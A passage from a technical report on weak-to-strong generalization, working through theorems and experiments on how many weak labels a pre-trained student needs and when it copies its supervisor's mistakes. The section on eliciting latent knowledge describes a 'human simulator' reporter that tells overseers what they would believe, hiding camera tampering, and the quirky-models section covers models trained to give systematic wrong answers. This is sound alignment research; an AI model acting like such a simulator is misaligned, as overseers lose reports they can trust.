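For example, suppose the teacher trained on 1,000 clean labels, D is 45,000, D′ is 11,000 and the student has a million features. The student would need about 2,000 clean labels, so training it on the teacher's 1,000 would fail. It needs about 22,000 weak labels, and the theorem guarantees success from there up to about 45,000 (own calculation, ignoring constants). Throughout this range, PCA on the student's features cannot find the favoured directions, so the weak labels supply information that the unlabelled data don't.

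The student succeeds because the teacher's mistakes are spread over thousands of low-variance directions. The teacher's direction has a tiny component along each of these and a small component along the true concept. The true direction stands out in the student's features, and there are too few labels to learn the others one by one, so the teacher's mistakes act like random noise even though they follow an exact rule. But Wu and Sahai expect ordinary gradient descent to copy the teacher once the weak labels far outnumber the student's features, which in the example means well over a million labels. They expect copying to begin earlier if the teacher's wrong direction has an intermediate variance in the student's features.

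These results hold in the limit of large n, and n may have to be very large before they are accurate. In the example, a teacher whose labels "look like guesses" would still be right about 60% of the time (own calculation). Wu and Sahai ran simulations with n = 50 and between 50 and about 160 weak labels. Where the theory predicted success, student accuracy rose with the number of labels, but without a sharp jump. A student that averaged the examples in each class, which resembles the first few steps of gradient descent, did considerably better than one that fitted every weak label.

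### Rival concepts

Mistakes do more damage when they follow a concept that the model represents well. The second reviewer's labels follow tidiness, which a language model that has read a great deal of code surely represents. Tidiness is a rival concept, a represented concept that predicts the labels better than the true one. Suppose 100 of the reviewer's labels break down as follows.

| The label agrees with | Snippets |
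|---|---|
| both security and tidiness | 65 |
| tidiness only | 20 |
| security only | 5 |
| neither | 10 |

The labels match the truth 70% of the time and the rival 85% of the time. Imagine a learner that compares two explanations: the labels track security with 30% mistakes, or they track tidiness with 15% mistakes. The average logarithm of the probability that each explanation gives to a label is

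security: 0.70·ln 0.70 + 0.30·ln 0.30 = −0.61
tidiness: 0.85·ln 0.85 + 0.15·ln 0.15 = −0.42.

Each label therefore adds, on average, about 0.19 nats of evidence for tidiness over security. (One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) If the learner's initial odds favor security by a million to one, tidiness has to make up ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats, which takes 13.8/0.188, or about 73 labels. Because labels vary by chance, the crossover typically comes between 45 and 100 labels. Making the initial odds ten times larger delays it by only 12 labels (own calculation).

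Too few labels are also a problem, because the learner must first distinguish security from concepts unrelated to the labels. Security gains only 0.08 nats per label over an unrelated concept, which agrees with half the labels. If there are ten such concepts, each initially as plausible as security, it takes about 64 labels to make security 20 times as likely as all ten together. The useful range is then 64 to 73 labels, which is narrower than the chance variation in the crossover. With 16,384 unrelated concepts, the lower limit is 154 labels, and tidiness usually becomes more likely than security before the learner has enough labels to identify security (own calculation).

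A developer can therefore collect too many labels as well as too few, and can't tell from the labels' accuracy which risk is greater. If the same 70% accurate labels matched tidiness only 65% of the time, security would explain them better and every extra label would help.

These counts are only a guide, because gradient descent doesn't explicitly compare explanations. Its equivalent of the initial preference is whatever makes training find one concept sooner than another, such as the concept's variance or its starting overlap with the model's output.

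### When the rival is the supervisor's own opinion

For every supervisor, the intended concept has at least one rival, a model of what the supervisor would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made this the centre of a research problem. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake picture. To predict that picture, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The problem is to train a "reporter", an added output that reads the predictor's internal state, to say whether the diamond is still there.

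People can supply labels only for situations they understand. At least two reporters would fit those labels. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into an answer. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, and those are the cases where the reporter is needed.

Christiano and colleagues point out that any human mistake in the training data favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. Suppose people are right 99% of the time and the simulator predicts their answers perfectly. The simulator then gains 0.056 nats per label over the translator, and about 250 labels cancel a million-to-one preference for the translator (own calculation, using the same method as for tidiness). If people made no mistakes, the two reporters would fit equally well and no number of labels would separate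 them.

Their report mostly sets human error aside, arguing that there are plausible ways to remove errors from the training set and that the problem is hard even without them. They mainly try to change the initial preference by adding a penalty to training that makes the simulator less attractive, and they look for a way around each penalty. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *ELK prize results*, discusses a reward for reporters whose answers depend closely on the predictor's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible.

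They also offer practical suggestions for when no full solution exists. One is to collect labels from people who are likely to make different mistakes, which makes it harder for a simulation of any one person to predict all the labels. Another is to train many reporters in different ways and treat an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering.

### Models trained to hold two answers

The argument depends on models that represent both the truth and a plausible error. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". With "Bob" in the prompt, the addition models accept a sum if its first digit is one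 too high, and the models asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another only check for words like "not" and "never".

The researchers trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts, using up to 4,000 correct labels, and then applied them to Bob's prompts. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. When they trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, the best method recovered 75% of the gap on average, but only 40% on science questions. The model therefore still represented the right answer when it gave the wrong one.

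In the reverse experiment, probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts did not simply switch to the model's correct output on Alice's prompts. The models seem to represent Bob's error as a separate concept, so whether a probe finds that error or the correct answer depends on the labels.

Leaving out the labels didn't solve the problem. One unsupervised method looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite answers. It recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when the training data also included Bob's prompts, even though the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of the direction meant "true". The method presumably did worse because Bob's answers are about as consistent as Alice's.

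These results show that the same activations can represent both the truth and a rival concept. They don't test the count of 73, because the probes were trained either entirely on correct answers or entirely on Bob's, not on labels that matched the truth 70% of the time and Bob 85% of the time. Both concepts were also deliberately added through fine-tuning, which may have made them easier to find than a concept learned in pre-training.

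### Stopping before the student copies

If a student learns the true function before it learns the teacher's mistakes, the developer can stop training in between. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) work out when stopping early helps in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. Their teacher and student are two-layer networks whose first layers are random and fixed. The teacher has few units, so even with unlimited correct labels it can only approximate the true function. The student has many more units and trains on unlimited labels from the teacher.

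Training teaches the student different parts of the teacher's function at different speeds. After time T, it has absorbed a fraction

1 − exp(−λT)

of the part that lies along a direction with variance λ in its own features. Say the truth lies along a direction with λ = 1, and the teacher's mistakes along directions with λ = 0.01. At T = 5, the student has absorbed 99% of the teacher's signal about the truth and 5% of the mistakes. At T = 500, it has absorbed 99% of the mistakes as well (own calculation). If training never stops, the student ends up with exactly the teacher's error, and simulations by Medvedev and colleagues show the gain disappearing in this way.

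Stopping training at the right time can greatly reduce the student's error. In a linear version of the model, the student's squared error is roughly the square of the teacher's. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of about 0.01. Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error can't fall below three quarters of the square of the teacher's, no matter when training stops. They conclude that weak supervision can't help a student much if its teacher is barely better than chance.

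This limit is consistent with Wu and Sahai's result because the two measure different things. A very poor teacher in this model gives answers close to zero, and the student learns to do the same. If the teacher's error is 0.9, a student whose training stops at the ideal point can output one tenth of the true value. Its squared error is then 0.81, but the sign of its output is always right (own calculation). Only the sign matters for a yes/no concept, so the limit doesn't rule out an accurate student.

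In online training, which uses each label once, stopping early is the same as using fewer labels. With a fixed dataset, the developer can keep all the labels and make fewer passes over them, which reduces random noise while giving the student less time to learn the labels' mistakes. The developer still needs some evidence about the truth to decide when to stop, because accuracy on held-out weak labels keeps improving as the student learns to copy those mistakes.

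Early stopping also relies on the student learning the true concept first. If tidiness accounts for more of the variance in the activations than security does, the student learns tidiness first, and stopping early makes the result worse.

### Do students correct their supervisors or copy them?

Theorists have reached opposite conclusions about ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) give conditions under which the student corrects its teacher. They assume the teacher's errors are systematic, meaning it always gives the same input the same label. If wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text, and the student usually gives neighbours the same answer, it can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes without also getting many of the correctly labelled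 examples wrong.

Let α be the teacher's error rate on one class of examples, and let c measure how well the correct and incorrect examples are connected. Leaving out examples on which the student's answer changes between neighbours, the bound is

student's true error ≤ (its disagreement with the weak labels) + α·(1 − 3c/2).

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. The student was a linear classifier on text representations from a pre-trained model. As expected from the bound, the student improved on the rule only for negative reviews, where c was about 0.85 and the error fell from 11% to 4%. On positive reviews, c was about 0.50 and the error rose from 33% to 35%.

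They also describe a student that would learn nothing useful because it sees only how often each word occurs. It can copy the teacher's rule exactly, instead of learning sentiment, by giving a large positive weight to "incredible", a large negative weight to "horrible" and no weight to any other word. The pre-trained representations apparently made that rule harder to express than the sentiment of the review.

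*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) concludes that fine-tuning on biased weak labels leaves the student with a minimum error that no number of labels can lower. The paper treats a language model as a mixture of latent concepts, each with its own direction, and fine-tuning as a way to make one of them dominant. The weak labels come from the right concept but are corrupted by either random noise or a bias. With noise alone, fine-tuning still gets the right answer on average but needs more data. With bias, pulling the student back towards its original behaviour doesn't remove the minimum error, because the original model is biased too.

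In one example, Somerstep and colleagues teach a strong model to talk like a pirate using answers from a weak model, Falcon 7B. Falcon's answers have the right style, but one wrongly gives John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. They propose showing the strong model a few weak answers in its prompt, having it answer the training questions itself, and then fine-tuning on those new answers. GPT-3.5, the strong model, picked up the style and correctly gave Paul Newman as the actor.

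In this report's terms, the few examples select a concept from a list, whereas fine-tuning on the weak labels fits a direction to them, including their errors. Selection works here on the assumption that the biased direction overlaps with only the right concept on the list, which makes that concept the closest entry. If the strong model also represented "a pirate who gets film facts wrong", the same examples could select that instead.

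The remedy has limits even without such a rival. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) show that the examples generally leave some probability on the wrong concepts, so the new labels never quite match ideal ones. They describe another procedure that would converge on the truth, but it is idealised and may not be practical. In their experiment on school mathematics problems, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo directly on weak answers taught it no mathematical reasoning.

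Most of this disagreement comes from what each side assumes about the student. In Lang and colleagues' theory, the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making others. In Somerstep and colleagues' theory, the biased answer is another direction, as easy to fit as the true one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) observes that existing explanations assume the student has greater capacity than its teacher, stronger regularisation or early stopping. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) adds that abstract frameworks like Lang and colleagues' typically don't guarantee that gradient descent will find the student they describe. So neither side's theorem settles what a fine-tuned language model will do. Burns and colleagues found large gains on language tasks and small ones in reward modelling, as one would expect if each side's assumption holds in some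 cases.

A supervisor can also move from one situation to the other when the data change. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that ordinary weak-label training then often leaves the student worse than its supervisors. Their method uses several weak models and learns how much weight to give each one while training the student. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method that tries to learn which individual labels to trust, and warns that confidently wrong labels can disrupt training under such a shift.

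*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes exactly how a supervisor's errors affect a student that is linear in the labels, such as a linear classifier on frozen activations trained with squared error. When the student can fit any function within a fixed space, it inherits the part of the supervisor's error that lies inside the space and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 when the largest errors lie outside the space and 6 when they don't.

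Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical weak labels and unlabelled data, but the supervisor that helps the student in one world harms it in the other. However much of this data a developer collects, they still need clean labels to tell which world applies. A few may be enough, because the number needed depends on how many unknowns remain about the supervisors rather than on the size of the student. With five supervisors to weigh against one another, there are at most four unknowns, even if the student has 1,000 activations.

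## Weak labels combined with pre-training

So far, the theorems about pre-training have assumed correct labels, and most of those about weak labels have covered only training a final layer on fixed features, where the student doesn't have to search for a direction. Two papers from May 2026 combine pre-training with weak labels. Yao and colleagues start the student close to the concept and find that about d weak labels are then enough. Awano and Suzuki (2026, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*) start it in a random direction within a known s-dimensional subspace that contains the concept, and find that about s^(3/2) weak labels are enough, however large d is. Both results require a good supervisor, and neither proves that training on weak labels makes the student more accurate than that supervisor on the concept itself.

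### Starting close to the concept

Yao and colleagues study Gaussian inputs with a spike, where the true label is f(w*·x). The supervisor labels inputs with f(u·x), which uses the same link f but a different direction u. These labels contain no random mistakes, so all of the supervisor's error comes from the angle between u and w*. The student has the same form, so it could copy the supervisor exactly.

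Pre-training again runs PCA on unlabelled inputs to find the student's starting direction. PCA does not determine which sign of that direction points towards the concept, so the student starts with whichever sign has the lower loss on the weak labels. It then takes one gradient step per weak label, with a step size γ proportional to 1/d. Because the links have k ≥ 3, a student that started in a random direction would make no progress with order d labels, even if the labels were correct.

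The PCA start helps because the flat saddle lies at zero overlap, while near w* the loss is shaped like a bowl for every k. At w* itself, the loss on correct labels curves upwards in every direction. If the link's derivatives are bounded, this curvature can't drop by more than half within a certain distance of w*, and that distance doesn't depend on d. The result is a basin around w*. Inside it, correct labels would pull w towards w* with a strength of at least μD, where D is the distance between w and w* and μ is half the guaranteed curvature at w*. The supervisor's errors add a push of strength at most φ, in an unknown direction. Together these give

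D × (net pull towards w*) ≥ μD² − φD.

The pull is therefore stronger than the push as long as D is greater than φ/μ.

The main theorem has four conditions. The spike must be strong enough for PCA to find it, and it must point close enough to w* for the student to start inside the basin. The supervisor's push φ must be at most half as strong as the guaranteed pull at the basin's edge. The step size must be small enough that noise from single examples doesn't carry w out of the basin.

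Under these conditions, the squared distance to the truth after n weak labels satisfies

average D² ≤ A·(2 − 2τ) + (1 − A)·(noise + 2φ²/μ²), with A ≈ exp(−γμn),

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. Here τ is the overlap at the basin's edge, so 2 − 2τ is the squared distance there. A starts at 1 and shrinks as labels come in. Because γ is proportional to 1/d, A becomes small once n is a large enough multiple of d. What remains is a floor. Its noise term is proportional to γd, so smaller steps reduce it, but the term 2φ²/μ² depends on the supervisor and no number of labels can lower it.

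The proof tracks how D² changes with each label. On average, each label reduces D² by a fraction γμ and adds a little noise. The difficult part is showing that w stays in the basin throughout training, because the inequality for the pull may fail outside the basin.

Jones-McCormick and colleagues showed that starting from PCA also takes about d labels when the labels are correct. The new theorem adds that a supervisor whose direction is slightly wrong limits the final accuracy but doesn't raise the exponent of d in the number of labels needed.

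### How large the basin is

Yao and colleagues calculate the basin's guaranteed radius for three links, with a spike of strength 0.05. It is 6.1° for a smoothed ReLU, 2.7° for a smoothed leaky ReLU without its linear part, and 0.6° for the hyperbolic tangent without its linear part. The first link has k = 1 and the second has k = 2 (own calculation), so only the third is the kind of concept the theorem is about. A yes/no classifier 0.6° from w* would already agree with the true concept on 99.7% of inputs.

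The guaranteed number of labels is also very large. For the hyperbolic tangent link, the fourth condition limits the step size to about 2·10⁻⁷/d, so reducing A to 0.37 takes about 340 million times d labels (own calculation). These constants come from a chain of worst-case estimates, and training would surely need far fewer labels in practice, but the theorem supports only the growth rate of the label count.

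The paper reports that the basin observed in simulations is much wider, at about 50°. This figure comes from an experiment where the researchers set the overlap between the spike and w* to 0.65, an angle of 49.5°, so a start that follows the spike was bound to end up near that angle. They did not keep increasing the angle to find where training fails, so they did not measure where the basin ends.

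Their measurements at that angle are also mixed. With the two stronger spikes, μ was greater than φ, which they treat as the sign of a working basin. But the pull towards w* was smaller than φ in both cases (0.245 against 0.288, and 0.185 against 0.218). Training could still succeed from there, because the supervisor's push may not point directly away from w*, but these numbers don't guarantee it.

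Other simulations used d = 200, a supervisor with an overlap of 0.5, and the link z³ − 3z, which the theorem doesn't strictly cover because its derivatives are unbounded. After 30 steps, the student was closer to the truth than its supervisor only when the spike's overlap with w* was above a threshold, which the paper puts at about 0.6. However, a student that starts above 0.5 is closer to the truth than this supervisor before training on any weak labels. The simulations also don't measure how many labels are needed, because each step used a gradient averaged over 50,000 examples.

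### Whether the student overtakes its supervisor

The error bound does not prove that training on weak labels takes the student past its supervisor. When the student's direction equals the supervisor's direction u, its loss on the weak labels is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero too. Suppose u lies inside the basin, at a distance D from w*. The inequality for the pull then becomes

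0 ≥ μD² − φD, which means φ ≥ μD.

The floor 2φ²/μ² is therefore at least 2D², which is twice the supervisor's squared error (own calculation), so a student could satisfy the bound and still be worse than its supervisor. If u lies outside the basin, the student started closer to the truth than u. The theorem then guarantees that the student stays in the basin, but not that the weak labels improve the student.

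The student can still overtake its supervisor in this setting, for a simpler reason. The average gradient on weak labels always lies in the plane spanned by the student's direction, the spike and u. If PCA has found the spike exactly, the student starts on it and, apart from noise, never leaves the plane that contains the spike and u. It moves from one towards the other, and along the way it is a blend of the two. If their errors point in unrelated directions, blending partly cancels them. With overlaps a and b between w* and the two directions, the best blend has a squared overlap of

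(a² + b² − 2a²b²) / (1 − a²b²)

(own calculation).

For example, suppose the spike has an overlap of 0.7 with w* and the supervisor has an overlap of 0.5. As yes/no classifiers, the spike would be right on 75% of inputs and the supervisor on 67%. The best blend of the two has an overlap of 0.75 and is right on 77%. If the spike's overlap is only 0.4, the student starts out worse than its supervisor, at 63%, but the best blend reaches 70%. If the spike's overlap is 0.1, the best blend is barely better than the supervisor.

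This agrees with the simulations. In one run, the student started with an overlap of 0.4, further from the truth than its supervisor, and still overtook it. Students that started at 0.7 or above improved quickly and then slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's error, while one that started at 0.1 never did better than the supervisor. Stopping early matters here too, because a student that trains for long enough ends up with the direction u.

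In this model, pre-training provides one estimate of the direction and weak labels provide a second. Combining them helps most when the two estimates are about equally good and their errors are unrelated. A student that starts at 0.9 can reach only 0.906 with a supervisor at 0.5, so such a supervisor adds little for a concept that PCA already locates well.

### Tests on checkpoints from pre-training

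Yao and colleagues also tested how pre-training affects language models, using 154 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two openly released models. They trained each checkpoint for one pass over 4,000 weak labels from smaller models, such as the versions with about a billion parameters. The task was reward modelling, with one dataset about helpfulness and another about harmlessness.

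The earliest checkpoints did no better than their supervisors. Accuracy then rose past the supervisor's level and eventually fluctuated without improving further. In Pythia, most failures occurred in roughly the first 15 checkpoints. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints most often at the start, so these 15 cover less than 3% of pre-training. For these tasks, most of the benefit of pre-training seems to arrive early.

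The researchers also trained a linear probe on correct labels at each checkpoint. Over the first 50 checkpoints, the probe's accuracy correlated with the student's. The table compares this correlation with the one between the student's accuracy and the model's ordinary evaluation loss, using R², the share of the variation that a straight line explains.

| Model and dataset | R² with probe accuracy | R² with evaluation loss |
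|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

In three of the four cases, the probe predicts success with weak labels better than the loss does. But the student was also a linear classifier, trained on top of a frozen network. The probe and the student use similar activations in the same way and differ mainly in whether their labels are correct, so I would expect them to improve together.

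Freezing the network also removes the obstacle the theorem describes. The usual loss for a linear classifier is convex and has no saddle, so training can start anywhere. The early checkpoints failed because their activations did not yet encode the concept linearly, not because the classifier started too far from the right direction. These experiments are good evidence that a student must already represent the concept, but they do not test whether a warm start helps a network that is still learning to represent it.

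The experiments also don't show how the number of labels needed changes during pre-training, because every checkpoint received the same 4,000. Measuring that would require varying the number of labels at each checkpoint and fine-tuning the whole network.

### Knowing only a subspace

Awano and Suzuki assume that pre-training has narrowed the concept to a subspace, but not to a single direction within it. As evidence that such subspaces exist, they cite work that extracted linear representations of more than 500 concepts from large models. In their model, a reward is the sum of contributions from several concepts, each of which has its own hidden direction, and the student has a separate group of neurons for each concept. The neurons for the target concept start in random directions within its s-dimensional subspace, so their typical overlap with the hidden direction is 1/√s instead of 1/√d.

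The supervisor is a small network specialised in the target concept, and it gives numerical scores. The link is an even polynomial with k greater than 2, such as He₄. To reach s^(3/2) labels, the student also relies on two changes to ordinary training.

The first is a transformation of the labels, in which the student limits each score y to a narrow range and then replaces it with y·exp(y), whose series expansion contains both y and y². Like squaring, this lowers the exponent to 2, the generative exponent of any even polynomial. The overlap then grows by a fixed percentage at each step.

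The other change is that the student generates its own examples instead of using a fixed dataset, and almost all of them lie in the target subspace. An input in that subspace has a length of about √s instead of √d, so each gradient contains less noise and the student can take larger steps. For example, a model that represents security would write code snippets that differ mainly in ways relevant to security, and the supervisor would score them.

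If every input lay in the subspace, these changes would reduce the number of labels to about s, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem allows an input to lie outside the subspace with probability below about s^(−1/2). Each such input can push a neuron out of the subspace, and to control these rare jumps the proof uses a step size of about s^(−3/2) instead of 1/s. The smaller step size raises the number of labels to s^(3/2).

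Burns and colleagues sometimes trained the strong model further on unlabeled, task-related text before training it on weak labels, which improved the results. Awano and Suzuki suggest that such text concentrates the inputs on the target subspace. This would come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions without requiring more labels, although it might also move neurons for other concepts into the same subspace.

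### Which ingredient reduces the count

The simulation used d = 1,024, s = 128, two concepts and the link function He₄. After 10,000 steps of training with weak labels, the target neurons with a suitable initialization had an overlap of about 0.95 with the hidden direction. In standard fine-tuning on correct labels, the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps.

The two methods use different labels, but standard fine-tuning also used inputs from the whole space and did not transform its labels. The table separates these factors, using the formulas from earlier sections with k = 4 (own calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms).

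| Starting direction and inputs | Labels unchanged | Labels transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Start and inputs from the whole space | 1.1 billion | 1,000 |
| Start in the subspace, inputs from the whole space | 17 million | 1,000 |
| Start and inputs in the subspace | 2.1 million | 130 |

The label transformation accounts for most of the difference. With transformed labels, training on inputs from the whole space takes about d labels, or 1,024, which is fewer than s^(3/2), about 1,450 here. The theorem guarantees an advantage over this method only when s is less than d^(2/3), about 100 here, and the simulation's s is slightly above that.

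The middle row describes standard fine-tuning in the simulation. Awano and Suzuki give a higher count for it, d²s or about 130 million, because they use a smaller step size. A learner that knew the subspace could project ordinary inputs onto it, because the target concept depends on nothing else. With correct, transformed labels, that learner would also be in the bottom row, so neither count is evidence that weak labels work better than correct ones.

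For yes/no labels, only the middle column applies, because transforming them has no effect. Knowing the subspace still reduces the count for plain online training from about a million to 16,000 for a concept with k = 3 (own calculation, same d and s). The theorem doesn't cover the code reviewer's labels, since it assumes numerical scores and an even link.

This result depends most on the dimension s, which the theory doesn't determine. The value of s^(3/2) rises from about 32 at s = 10 to about 11,000 at s = 500. Finding a linear representation of a concept shows that a direction exists, but it doesn't show how small a subspace a developer could identify without labels.

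### How good the supervisor has to be

The theorem requires every neuron in the supervisor to overlap with the hidden direction by at least about 1 − s^(−1/2), a minimum that rises with the size of the subspace. For s = 128 it is 0.91, or an angle of 24°. A yes/no classifier at that angle would be right on 87% of inputs. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time because their direction is off would have an overlap of only 0.59 (own calculation).

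The student's guaranteed error can't fall below the supervisor's. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses its supervisor because it learns the target concept and also keeps other concepts, which the specialised supervisor never had. Burns and colleagues instead compared the two models on the same task. In Awano and Suzuki's simulation, the supervisor's directions were the true ones plus a little noise. The paper's description of that noise seems to imply an overlap with the true directions of about 0.995 (own calculation), so the student, at 0.95, would have been slightly less accurate than the supervisor.

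Training a supervisor this good takes many correct labels, even when it also starts in the right subspace. Awano and Suzuki prove that about d^(k/2)·s^((k−2)/2) are enough in that case. For the simulation, that is about 130 million labels, or 13,000 times the number the student used. The simulation avoided this training by constructing the supervisor from the answer.

Transferring a concept from a supervisor that already has it therefore takes s^(3/2) weak labels. This is the relevant number if the supervisor is a person with the necessary expertise or a model trained for another purpose. A developer who would have to train the supervisor first could instead train the student directly on the same correct labels.

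### Keeping the student's other concepts

Surfacing one concept can damage the model's representation of another. In the simulation, the two concepts' directions had an overlap of 0.3, so neurons that already represented the second concept began with about that much overlap with the target direction, compared with about 0.09 for the neurons meant to learn the target concept. With standard fine-tuning and k = 4, the overlap grows at a rate proportional to its cube, which gives the second concept's neurons a large advantage. They turned towards the target first and reached an overlap of about 0.8 with it, losing their original direction before the target's own neurons had converged.

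Awano and Suzuki prove that this happens in standard fine-tuning whenever the two concepts are similar enough, which roughly means their overlap is above 1/√s. With their own method, growth is proportional to the overlap, so a head start matters less. The second concept's neurons also receive smaller updates if they greatly outnumber the target's neurons, or if the second concept has less weight in the reward. Under those conditions, the theorem limits how far the second concept's neurons can turn. The simulation used 512 neurons for the second concept and 64 for the target, and the 512 neurons' overlap with the second concept stayed close to 1.

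These results concern only the directions of the neurons, but the student must also learn how much each neuron contributes to its output. The supervisor's scores contain no information about other concepts, so training these output weights on the scores would tend to switch the other concepts off. The paper suggests penalising weights for moving too far from their initial values, but doesn't analyse this. Standard fine-tuning with a similar penalty might also avoid the forgetting.

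### Earlier results on learning new features from weak labels

A student can also learn something new from weak labels and get the rest from pre-training. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This requires vocabulary and grammar, which are easy to learn but specific to the task, and reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful in many tasks. In the paper's model, the label is the sum of an easy function with k = 1 and a hard one with a larger k, each with its own direction.

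The supervisor learns from on the order of d correct labels and picks up only the easy direction. The student already has the hard direction from pre-training. After a single gradient step on the order of d weak labels, the student has some overlap with the easy direction and keeps some with the hard one. The theorem shows that both overlaps stay above zero as d grows, but it doesn't show that the student becomes accurate. The student doesn't need to learn the hard direction from the weak labels, so the number of weak labels needed depends only on the easy direction.

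Moniri and Hassani also study linear models, and they represent pre-training as a weaker penalty on weights along a learned direction. When both models penalize weights equally in all directions, the student can beat its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was so small that the supervisor fitted noise. A student whose learned direction is close enough to the true one can beat its supervisor even when the supervisor's penalty was ideal.

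A student can overtake its supervisor without pre-training. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the student is a small convolutional network that starts from random weights, and its supervisor is a linear model. Each input contains noise and two signals, each of which may be easy or hard. The hard signals appear with either sign, so a linear model can't use them, and the supervisor does no better than chance when both signals are hard. When one is easy and the other is hard, the supervisor gets the label right because of the easy signal, and the student can learn the hard signal from that example.

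This requires a number of weak labels proportional to d, with a constant that depends on how strong and how common the hard signals are. In a simulation with d = 2,000, the formula gives about 150, up to an unknown constant factor (own calculation). The supervisor was right on 85% of test examples. With 75 weak labels, the student fitted every label but did only about as well as its supervisor. With 2,000 it did better, and with 20,000 it became nearly perfect early in training, then got worse as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

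In a test on modified images of handwritten digits, the student was 1.4 percentage points worse than its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. This rise and fall fits the theory. The differences at 500 and 2,500 labels are within the variation between runs, while the gain at 1,000 is about twice that variation.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge such results and argue only that pre-training is necessary in practice for language models. The hard signals here resemble a concept with k = 2, which takes about d labels to learn from scratch, up to a logarithmic factor. For concepts with k of 3 or more, a student without pre-training would again have to escape the saddle.

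The table compares the four results, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Result | Weak labels needed | At d = 1,000 | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | d | 1,000 | A start inside the basin around the concept and a supervisor with a small enough bias |
| Awano and Suzuki | s^(3/2) | 32 for s = 10, 1,000 for s = 100 | The concept's subspace, inputs almost entirely from it, numerical scores, an even link and a supervisor with an overlap of at least about 1 − s^(−1/2) |
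| Moniri and Hassani | d | 1,000 | The hard direction, with only an easy one (k = 1) left to learn |
| *From Linear to Nonlinear* | d | 1,000 | No pre-training, but enough examples in which an easy signal accompanies the hard one |

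## How the count depends on the way the model is trained or read

The number of labels needed to surface a represented concept can vary widely with the method used. Most of the theorems so far describe gradient descent on a single vector of weights, but developers have more options. A linear probe reads the concept from frozen activations. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices, and full fine-tuning trains all of the weights. Putting examples in the prompt changes no weights.

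### Probes and concept vectors

The simplest probe is a difference of class means. The developer averages the activations of the snippets labelled insecure, subtracts the average for those labelled secure, and uses the result as the concept's direction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes this method and another common one, which uses the weight vector of a linear classifier as the direction. Steering means adding such a vector to the activations while the model runs, which pushes its output towards the concept.

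When the classes are equally large, the difference of means is just twice the average of label times activation, the statistic from earlier sections. Suppose the concept lies along an activation with variance v, and the other activations have variances v₁, v₂ and so on. An activation that varies little adds little error to the average and also has little effect on the classifier's answers. The noise therefore behaves as if there were only

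D = (v₁/v)² + (v₂/v)² + …

irrelevant activations, and about 7D clean labels give a classifier that is right 86% of the time (own calculation, for a threshold on Gaussian activations). The effective dimension in earlier sections did not square these ratios, because it measured errors in the direction instead of errors in the answers.

Unregularised linear regression corrects for the variances, so every ratio becomes 1 and D is the number of other activations. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, lies in between. It replaces each variance v with v/(v + ρ), where ρ is the strength of the penalty. The table gives the number of clean labels needed for 86% accuracy when there are 1,000 activations and the j-th has variance 1/j (own calculation, with variances known from unlabelled data).

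| Concept lies along | Class means | Ridge, ρ = 0.1 | Unregularised regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st activation | 5 | 70 | 7,000 |
| 10th activation | 1,100 | 260 | 7,000 |
| 100th activation | 115,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

All three methods are linear probes on the same activations. Regularisation favours high-variance directions, so it reduces the number of labels needed when the concept lies in one and increases it otherwise.

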